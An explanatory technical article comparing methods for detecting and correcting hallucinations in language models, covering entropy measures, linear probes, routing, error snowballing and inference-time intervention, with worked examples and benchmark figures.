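# Detecting versus correcting hallucinations in language models, and intervening at the layers where errors arise

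## What detecting and correcting a hallucination involve

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next and writing them out a piece at a time. When it answers a question this way, it can produce a hallucination, which is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Researchers disagree about exactly what the term covers. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes logical contradictions along with factual errors and fabrications. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for confident errors, so a wrong answer that begins "I am not sure, but" doesn't count.

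Once a model is in use, there are broadly two ways to deal with its hallucinations. Detection, or flagging, scores an answer for the risk that it is false and leaves the text as it is. Correction changes the model's computation, or the finished text, so that a true statement takes the place of the false one. Some researchers go further and propose making the change at the particular stage of the computation where the error arises. (Lamba and colleagues also discuss prevention, meaning changes to the training data or the training itself, which happens before any of this.)

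### How a model produces a token

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in small models and more than a hundred in some large ones. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions. For example, the vector at the end of a question about a bridge can take in information about which bridge the question named. The attention part consists of many small units, called heads, that work in parallel. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

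Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that for layer ℓ

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where h is the running vector, a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. The running vector is known as the residual stream. Because everything in it is a sum, an experimenter can add a further term of their own while the model runs, which is the technique called steering.

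After the last layer, an output head converts the vector at the final position into a score s(w) for every token w in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), where the sum is over all tokens v. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The last position of the prompt therefore predicts the first token of the answer, and each new token becomes the position that predicts the next one (Huang, 2026, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*). Changing the vector once, at the end of the prompt, is a different intervention from changing it again at every new token.

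The Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed in a storm in December 1879, and its replacement opened in 1887. Suppose a model has written "The bridge collapsed in 18" and now assigns a probability of 48% to "87" and 41% to "79". (The figures are invented.) It writes "87". The probabilities describe which token is likely to follow in text of this kind, and the procedure never checks the sentence against a record of what happened.

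### Errors of fact and conflicts with a document

Many systems give the model a document along with the question, so an answer can fail either by being false or by lacking support in the document. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the former holder of an office. If someone asks who holds the office today, copying the name from the passage is faithful but false, while giving the current holder's name is correct but unsupported by the passage.

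*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) makes the same distinction for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the model. The paper separates factual hallucinations, which are wrong answers, from grounding violations, which are answers that the collection doesn't support, whether or not they are true. Tests on well-known facts tend to miss grounding violations because the model has often learned the right answer in training.

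The two standards can conflict. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) uses a passage altered to say that human cells have 2 chromosomes. In its "open-book" test, the right answer is 2, and answering 46 counts as a hallucination. A method that makes a model rely more on its documents would do well on this test, but it would also make the model repeat a wrong date from a bad document. Results on one kind of error therefore provide little evidence about the other, and the disputes over detection and correction mostly concern errors of fact.

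### Four outcomes for one wrong answer

Suppose a language model generates the false claim that the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1887. Without intervention, the reader gets no warning that the date is wrong. A detector can flag the claim as doubtful, but the reader still sees 1887 and somebody has to look up the year. The system might instead replace the claim with "I don't know the year", which researchers call abstention. This removes the error but doesn't supply the correct year. Correcting the error requires changing the date to 1879.

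Detecting and correcting hallucinations are different tasks and need different measures. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly, and a detector flags 25 of the answers, 20 of which are wrong. The detector's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 20/25, or 80%. Its recall, the share of errors it catches, is 20/30, or 67%. Both depend on the score an answer needs to be flagged. To compare detectors without fixing that threshold, researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random false answer above a random true one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

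The system might withdraw all 25 flagged answers. Or it might try to correct them, fixing 8 of the 20 wrong ones but making 2 of the 5 correct ones wrong.

| What happens to the 25 flagged answers | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy over all questions | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Flagged for the reader | 70 | 30 (20 with a warning) | 0 | 70% | 30% |
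| Withdrawn | 65 | 10 | 25 | 65% | 13% |
| Sent for correction | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76% | 24% |

Correction gives the highest accuracy here, and withdrawal gives the fewest errors. Flagging changes neither accuracy nor the number of errors, so its value depends entirely on what readers do with the warnings. For systems that sometimes decline to answer, Huang calculates the share of all questions that end in an error by multiplying the share answered by the error rate among the answers given. For the withdrawn row, that is 0.75 × 0.133, or 10%. A system can lower this figure just by answering fewer questions, so a report of fewer errors means little without the share of questions answered.

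Evaluations of corrections should also measure the damage they do. Huang cites a comparison of two programs, EFEC and RARR, that revised the same drafts using the same retrieved evidence. On one set of questions, EFEC improved the drafts' support in the evidence by 12.9 percentage points and RARR by 8.0, but EFEC preserved the draft's intended meaning in 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR.

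### How often leading models guess

False answers remain common in the strongest models of late 2026, although the rate varies enormously between them. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, run by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall with questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it cannot give the right answer, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

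Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's progress has been uneven, since the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

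A low hallucination rate mostly reflects a willingness to abstain. In the invented example above, withdrawing the flagged answers gives a rate of 29%, while correcting them leaves it at 100% because the corrected system never declines to answer. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, introduced with the test (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. Withdrawal would score 55 and correction 52.

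The real results show the same tension. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more than Argon, but it answers 58% of questions correctly against Argon's 48%, and its net score is higher. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50% imply that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and about 17% wrongly. Carbon answered fewer correctly but only about 5% wrongly, which gives it a higher net score of 54. That order could reverse if a wrong answer subtracted fewer points than a correct one adds. The third-lowest hallucination rate on the test's current page, 8%, is that of LFM3-1.7B, which, judging by its name, has only 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

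### When a method can act

Huang sorts intervention methods by what they change: the evidence in the prompt, the model's internal states, the token probabilities, the claims in a finished draft, or the decision whether to answer. These categories roughly follow the order in which a model produces an answer.

Before the model generates its first token, a system can search for an article on the Tay Bridge and add it to the prompt. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, can estimate the risk of an error from the vector at the end of the prompt, before there is any generated text to check. An engineer can also steer the model at this stage.

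During generation, a method can adjust the internal states or the token probabilities at each step, so that "79" becomes more probable than "87". Huang observes that once the model has named the wrong person, adjusting the tokens that follow may only produce a fluent sentence about that person. The method then has to go back and correct the name.

After the model has finished writing, a program can split the text into claims and check each against retrieved documents, or ask the model the same question several more times and see whether the answers agree. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it consistently. The system can then flag, delete or rewrite a claim, depending on the result.

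Finished text can be checked without access to the model's internals, but reading or editing activations requires the weights, which the leading American companies do not release for their best models. Most published evidence on internal methods therefore comes from open-weight models of up to about 70 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the models people use most.

### Facts the model lacks and facts it fails to produce

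Suppose someone rewords the question and asks what year a storm brought down the first railway bridge over the Tay. If the model now answers 1879, it already had the fact but failed to produce it the first time. If it gives a wrong year for every wording, it probably lacks the fact, and rearranging the information it does have can't be expected to supply it.

Simhi and colleagues, who later tested steering at different points in the model, built this distinction into their data. They sampled five answers to each question and classified the fact as known to the model if four or five answers were correct, unknown if none were, and uncertain otherwise. They kept only the known facts, reasoning that a steering vector adds no new knowledge.

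Kim and colleagues apply a broader test to wrong answers. They vary the wording, the instructions and the sampling method, without adding hints. If any variant yields the correct answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation". On two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. Seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected, on average, 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that fetched outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

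The gap supports the idea that internal correction works on facts the model already has, though the boundary between confabulations and semantic illusions is not entirely firm. A confabulation could always turn out to be a semantic illusion under one more paraphrase, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on the number of missing facts. Kim and colleagues leave open whether methods that act on internal states can recover facts that no prompt elicits.

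Some errors in the strongest models are correctable because the model has encoded the fact but fails to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original text up to the point where the answer appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% without "thinking", the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not produce directly. To be credited with recalling a fact, a model had to answer four questions about it, two of them with the relation reversed, so models would have recalled some of the "lost" facts if asked an easier question. Facts from Wikipedia are also among the most likely to appear in a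 model's training data, so encoding rates may be lower for other facts.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different experimental design. Models answered questions about scientists by choosing between two candidates, and separate questions tested whether they knew the facts that decided each choice. In one Claude setting, the model answered both separate questions correctly for 60.66% of its wrong choices. Complete ignorance of the deciding facts explained at most 5.50% of errors.

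Language models probably contain much of the information that internal correction needs, at least for well-documented facts. If a model never learned a fact, the system has to consult an outside source, warn the reader or decline to answer.

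## The case for detecting errors and leaving the text alone

A detector that only flags claims cannot turn a true statement into a false one. In the invented example above, correction made two right answers wrong. A false alarm leaves a correct date in place, though a reader may waste time checking it or stop believing it.

Flagging also leaves the decision to someone who knows how much a mistake would matter. A lawyer might want to check every citation with a 5% risk of being false, while a person settling a bet about the Tay Bridge might ignore any risk below 50%. The same detector can serve both because it produces a score, and each can choose their own threshold.

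Detectors are also easier to test than correction methods. Given answers labeled true or false, a researcher can calculate how well the detector's scores separate the two, and can repeat the calculation when the model or the subject changes. Testing a correction method requires checking newly written text, including the parts that were right before.

Most detectors rely on token probabilities, agreement among several answers to the same question, or the model's internal activations.

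### Output confidence

The detectors that need the least computation use probabilities that the model computes anyway. One measure, perplexity, is 1 divided by the probability of the chosen token. If the model writes "87" with a probability of 48%, the perplexity is about 2.1, compared with 1.01 for a token with a probability of 99%. Another measure, entropy, uses the probabilities of all tokens v in the vocabulary: H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v). It is 0 when the model puts all the probability on one token and rises as the probability spreads out. A name or date usually takes up several tokens, so a detector can use the highest value among them.

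These measures don't separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that give 1879 but divide it between "It collapsed in 1879" and "The bridge fell in 1879", which raises the entropy of the first token even though the model is confident of the date. Low entropy on a false answer is a worse failure, and it can occur when the model assigns high probability to a popular misconception. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common false beliefs, *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) reports an AUC of only 0.54 for output entropy.

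### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the problem of wording by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Sort the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
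3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster c to get P(c), rescale these so that they sum to 1, and calculate the semantic entropy: SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where the sum is over clusters.

If the model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, P(c) can be the share of sampled answers in cluster c. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performs about as well.

Suppose six of ten answers about the Tay Bridge give 1887, three give 1879 and one gives 1881. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). If all ten answers gave different years, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. If they all gave the same year, it would be 0, even if that year were wrong.

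Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover errors that a model repeats consistently. They aimed at wrong answers that change with the random seed, and called these "confabulations". Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, errors that survive every rewording.

Arbitrary errors seem to have been common in the models of the time. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over whole answers and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and performance hardly changed with size.

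The clustering can go wrong. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of a television service, one sample gave the year 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The method counted these as different meanings and raised a false alarm. Long answers need extra work, because a resampled paragraph may discuss something else. For biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

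Semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of meaning comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers that all differ require 45 pairwise comparisons, each in two directions, while ten that agree require only nine, because each new answer is compared with just one member of an existing cluster. Badu reports that five samples took 120.5 milliseconds per token, compared with 24.1 for the model alone. That is exactly five times as long, so the figure apparently leaves out the comparisons. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes a method that takes less computation, estimating semantic entropy from the model's hidden states (its internal activations) instead of sampling.

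### How researchers train a probe

A probe reads a vector that the model has already computed, so it needs no extra answers. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies the vector h at some chosen layer by a list of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

To find w and b, a researcher collects answers from the model, saves their vectors and labels each answer true or false. The labeling accounts for most of the expense. A program then adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for a false claim and −ln(1 − p) for a true one. For a false claim, the loss is 0.11 if the probe assigns a risk of 0.9 and 2.30 if it assigns a risk of 0.1.

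*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of this approach on long answers. They looked for false entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these occupy definite tokens and a detector can score them as they appear. They gave models more than 20,000 prompts that asked for as much specific detail as possible on subjects including medicine, law and biography. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated. Labelling one answer cost about $0.70.

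Every token in an entity inherits its label, which creates a difficulty. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. If the probe gives the tokens risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, it has found the error, but a loss calculated token by token still punishes it heavily for the first two. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two terms:

L = (1 − ω) Σ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ).

BCE is the cross-entropy loss described above, and y is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported. The first sum runs over all tokens i, with a weight wᵢ of 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 for the rest. The second sum runs over entities s and uses only the highest-scoring token in each, so it is small when at least one token in each false entity scores high and every token in each true entity scores low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and gradually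 concentrates on the most informative ones.

### How well the probes worked

Obeso and colleagues placed the probe 95% of the way through the model's layers. They also tried a stronger version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the weights of the earlier layers. These are the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test set | Output entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
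|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, not used in training) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning, not used in training) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The comparison on long answers may be somewhat unfair to semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues sampled ten continuations from just before each entity, whereas Farquhar and colleagues first turned the claim into a question. The lead over output entropy is just as large and doesn't depend on how semantic entropy was sampled.

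The linear probe's advantage is less certain on short answers. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, output entropy scored 0.94 on TriviaQA and the probe scored 0.92. Roy and colleagues also found that output confidence beat probes on trivia. The TriviaQA test is fairly easy because it includes only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or incorrectly in all five.

The result for mathematics is surprising because the probes were trained only on names, dates and similar details. It suggests that they detect some broader sign of error. The probes also work on text by other models. When Obeso and colleagues ran each of five models over answers from the other four, the AUCs were typically within 0.02–0.04 of those for the model's own answers. A company could therefore run an open-weight model over a closed model's output and flag errors without access to the closed model's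 activations, though it would have to pay for the second model. Probes from larger models did better, and text by larger models was harder to judge, perhaps because it contains true facts that a smaller model never learned.

Farquhar and colleagues were less favourable about probes. Theirs had an average AUC of 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and did worse on unfamiliar question sets. But they used the model's final hidden state and 400 training examples per question set, whereas Obeso and colleagues used an earlier layer and about 25,000 examples. The kind of example also matters. When tested on long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 below those trained on long ones. The gap was under 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones.

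A provider could also ask the model whether a sentence it wrote contains a hallucination. This gave AUCs of 0.81–0.89 on short answers but only 0.58–0.68 on long ones.

All these results depend on the quality of Claude's labels. A human who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages adapted from Wikipedia, Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. The probe's AUC of 0.90 on long answers therefore measures agreement with an imperfect annotator, and its accuracy against the truth could be somewhat higher or lower.

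The adapters also weaken the argument that detection is harmless. Unlike a linear probe, they change the model's activations and hence its text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the default adapter settings gave an AUC of 0.894, but the altered model won only 34% of comparisons with the original on general writing tasks. Penalizing departures from the original model's token probabilities raised the win rate to 53% and lowered the AUC by 0.004, so the penalty is worth using to get the stronger detector without damaging the answers.

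Even the better detector makes many mistakes. The probe with adapters caught 72% of the false entities in Llama-3.3-70B's long answers at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. If an answer contained 100 entities and 20 were false, the probe would flag about 22, including 8 true ones, and miss about 6 false ones.

### When a flag leaves the reader without an answer

One objection to flagging doubtful answers is that it leaves readers without an answer they can rely on. Withholding those answers has the same drawback, and it also removes some correct ones.

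Obeso and colleagues tested a system on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, that stopped and wrote "I don't know" whenever the detector's score for any token rose above 0.5. For Llama-3.3-70B, the accuracy of the answers given rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and right answers from about 21 to 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Under the net score described earlier, the system improves from −34 to about 0, but Obeso and colleagues consider losing half the correct answers impractical for most users. Showing the withheld answers with a warning would have preserved about 12 correct answers per 100 questions, along with about 45 wrong ones.

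A better reply to the objection is that a system can use a flag to decide when to look elsewhere for the answer. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router that does this. While a small model starts on its answer, a detector reads the activations for the question and estimates whether the model will get it right. If the risk of error is low, the user gets the small model's answer with no delay. Otherwise the router sends the question to a stronger model, or to one that can search for documents.

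Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector is a small neural network with at most 37 million parameters, and it adds less than 0.1% to the computation for a single token. To train it, they had the model answer each question once and had GPT-4o mark the answer against a reference. Using only the question, the detector for Qwen-2.5-7B reached AUCs of 0.82–0.87 on four question sets, compared with 0.74–0.81 for semantic entropy. Including the answer raised this to 0.87–0.94, but then the system has to wait for the answer. Performance on one question set peaked around layer 20 of 28, and they suggest that the last layers discard information that isn't needed to choose the next token. As the model grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the AUC held steady on one question set and improved on another.

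Bhatnagar and colleagues, however, reported only how accuracy on TriviaQA changes as the detector rejects more questions, not how accurate the complete router is. Accuracy starts at 85.7%, rises to 91.6% when the detector rejects the most doubtful 20%, and reaches 97.7% when it rejects 60%. The first two figures imply that about 12 of the first 20 answers rejected in every 100 were right. The router would still be useful, because the stronger model would probably get those right as well, but more than half of the extra calls would be unnecessary. The 85.7% figure also needs explaining, because the paper's label counts give the same model an accuracy of 56.7% on TriviaQA.

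In other settings, a person can take the place of the stronger model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in medical work, one of several safeguards meant to reduce risk, not eliminate it. That seems right where an expert has to review the output anyway and the flag only directs their attention. The argument is weaker for a member of the public who has no easy way to check the output. Detection can also be used in training, as in RLFR, which uses probe scores as a reward.

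### Errors that detectors miss

The most serious gap in detection is errors that a model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 15 further answers to each question and separated errors that stayed the same every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy had AUCs of 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36–0.54 on the consistent ones. That failure follows almost directly from how the groups were defined, but probes also did worse on the consistent errors, with AUCs of 0.75–0.86 compared with 0.86–0.96 on the varying ones. In models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer with size, but consistent ones did not. Detectors based on disagreement may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

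Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues ran a second model over each answer and combined probes on the two models, which raised the AUC for detecting consistent errors to 0.81–0.93.

Language models make some errors even though they have the right answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found that 9–43% of such errors in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. A system that corrects only what a confidence-based detector flags would tend to miss these high-certainty errors, even though the model's own knowledge could repair them.

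Kim and colleagues found a related problem in seven detectors based on uncertainty. The detectors gave their highest average risk score, 0.61, to answers in which the model admitted doubt, though readers hardly need a warning about those. Errors that persisted after rewording scored 0.54. When the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", it replaced most of these persistent errors with admissions of doubt. The detectors missed about half of the remaining errors, though the rate varied widely between methods. As a model gets better at abstaining, its remaining errors may therefore be harder to detect.

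Probes on a model's hidden states can detect some errors that the model states confidently. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 65% of wrong reasoning traces expressed high confidence while a probe rated them as probable errors. But *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found a less consistent benefit in six diffusion models for code, which refine a whole draft over several passes instead of writing it token by token. Probes detected signs of correctness in all six but did not consistently outperform output confidence.

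In long answers, one fabrication often leads to another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested four Qwen3 models and found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on fabricated claims that directly followed another fabrication than on the first in the series. These later fabrications were nearly four times as common as first ones. Once a model has invented a person, the details it invents about their career follow from that, so its samples agree and entropy is lower. A detector that runs during generation could stop at the first fabrication, where the signal is stronger, but one that scores each finished claim separately will tend to miss the later ones.

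Finally, a statement can be false even though everything it names is real. For example, an answer might say that a real scientist joined a real academy in a year when someone else did. Obeso and colleagues' annotator sometimes caught such errors by marking a whole phrase, but their method mainly targets individual names, dates and figures. They also didn't design it to detect faulty reasoning or answers that contradict a supplied document.

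## The case for correcting errors during generation

Someone who asks when the Tay Bridge collapsed wants the year, and a warning beside a wrong year doesn't provide it. When the answer is correct, the reader also doesn't have to do anything further. This matters for people who can't check a claim themselves, and for software that passes a model's output straight to another program.

Errors are worth correcting while the model is still writing because one false statement tends to lead to others, and because models often contain the right answer when they give a wrong one. If both are true, a small early correction could prevent several errors without any outside source.

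### How one error leads to others

A model generates each token from all the text before it, including its own mistakes. If it wrongly writes that a bridge collapsed in 1887, any cause it then gives will tend to fit that year.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 1,500 yes/no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" at least 95% of the time and justified the answer afterwards. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factors 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. When each model was shown its own false claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models apparently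 made many of these claims only because they had already committed to an answer. But every claim in this check was false, so a general tendency to reply "no" would also raise the rejection rates.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators, and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Leading models now commonly reason before they answer, so committing to an answer in the first word is less of a problem than it was in 2023. A mistake early in the reasoning can still lead to more errors. When GPT-4 reasoned first and still failed, about 95% of the failures included claims that it rejected when asked about them separately.

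Chakrabarti found that follow-on fabrications were nearly four times as common as first ones. If every follow-on fabrication depended on the first in its series, preventing the first ones would also prevent all the others, which make up just under 80% of the total. In practice it would probably prevent fewer of them, because a model that invents one detail about an obscure person might well have invented the next one anyway.

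### Evidence that the right answer is present

Calderon and colleagues' tests showed that models encode many facts they fail to recall. Experiments on internal activations support the same conclusion.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict whether an answer was correct. The probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the AUC there was 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the end of the response. Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30–40 percentage points on some types of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer, but made little difference where the model was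 already mostly right. They presented this as a diagnostic tool, not as a way of reducing errors.

A probe can only choose the right answer if the model has produced it at least once. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested what happens when it hasn't. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and defined the model's knowledge as

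K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The score can come from the model's token probabilities or from a probe on its hidden states. If the probe gives a higher K than any score based on token probabilities, the model has what is called hidden knowledge. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40% higher in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

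Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and on 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. When they added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of the questions, although the model had never generated it. Sampling more answers and picking the best is practically useless for such questions. Choosing the sample that the probe ranked highest improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over the model's ordinary answer. The improvement would have been another 40% if the samples had included the missing correct answers. This is perhaps the best argument for changing the computation that produces the answer, because filtering samples cannot recover a correct answer that is not among them.

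Still, recognition is easier than recall. A person who can't remember who wrote a novel may be able to pick the name from a list, and the experiment likewise supplied the right answer along with wrong ones. It shows that the activations distinguish between them, but not that a small intervention would have made the model generate the right one.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) found that models can fail to use information they have just read. Each prompt assigned a word to a label, such as KEY1 = [apple], followed by filler text, a competing assignment such as KEY2 = [banana], and more filler, then asked for the value of KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20% of the time. When it picked a wrong word from the roughly 50 candidates, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right word 73.9% of the time, compared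 with about 2% for guessing.

That was the best of four settings. The probe's accuracy was 39.0% with twice as much filler, and 35.4% and 12.4% in a harder task that assigned several values to the same label and asked for the first. The correct word was in the prompt every time, so the result is weak evidence about facts learned in training. Karim and colleagues almost eliminated the errors by restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400, but it works only if whoever writes the prompt already has the answer.

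### Inference-time intervention

If the activations contain a sign of the truth, an obvious experiment is to strengthen it. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, did this with a method usually called ITI, which adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. They developed it on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. The method has four steps:

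1. Run 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labeled true or false, through the model. Record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a separate linear probe on each head and rank the heads by the accuracy of their probes. Many do no better than chance, while the best in LLaMA-7B reached 83.3%. Keep the top K heads. Li and colleagues chose 48 of the model's 1,024.
3. For each chosen head, subtract the average output on false answers from the average output on true ones. This gives a "truthful" direction θ. Measure the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along that direction.
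4. While the model writes, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head, and repeat this for every new token. The number α sets the strength, and they used 15 for LLaMA-7B.

In the notation used earlier, the contribution of attention in layer ℓ changes from a(ℓ) to

a(ℓ) + α Σ Q(h) σ(h) θ(h),

where the sum is over the chosen heads h in that layer and the matrix Q(h) converts a head's output into a vector for the residual stream. The added term is the same for every token, so an engineer can store it in the model's weights and run the altered model at almost no extra cost. It also means that ITI pushes right answers as hard as wrong ones.

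TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a true answer, so researchers usually report the share of answers that are both true and informative. ITI raised this share from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. For LLaMA-7B itself, the share rose from 30.5% to 43.5% when Li and colleagues used 5% of the questions to find the directions. In a separate comparison, the truthful direction gave 42.3% and a random one 31.2%, so the choice of direction matters. But putting example questions and answers in LLaMA-7B's prompt worked better than ITI alone, giving 49.5%, and adding ITI to the examples raised that only to 51.4%.

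The method also produced more answers that were true but uninformative. For Vicuna, another relative of LLaMA-7B, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while the share both true and informative rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. True but uninformative answers therefore grew from about 4% to 15% of the total. At higher values of α, models replied "I have no comment" more often. LLaMA-7B also became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its cross-entropy loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48, which means it gave the actual next token a probability roughly a quarter lower on average.

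Directions found on TruthfulQA helped a little on other questions. LLaMA-7B's accuracy at choosing the right answer over a plausible false one rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. These tests compared the probabilities of given answers, so they don't show that the model would write better answers itself.

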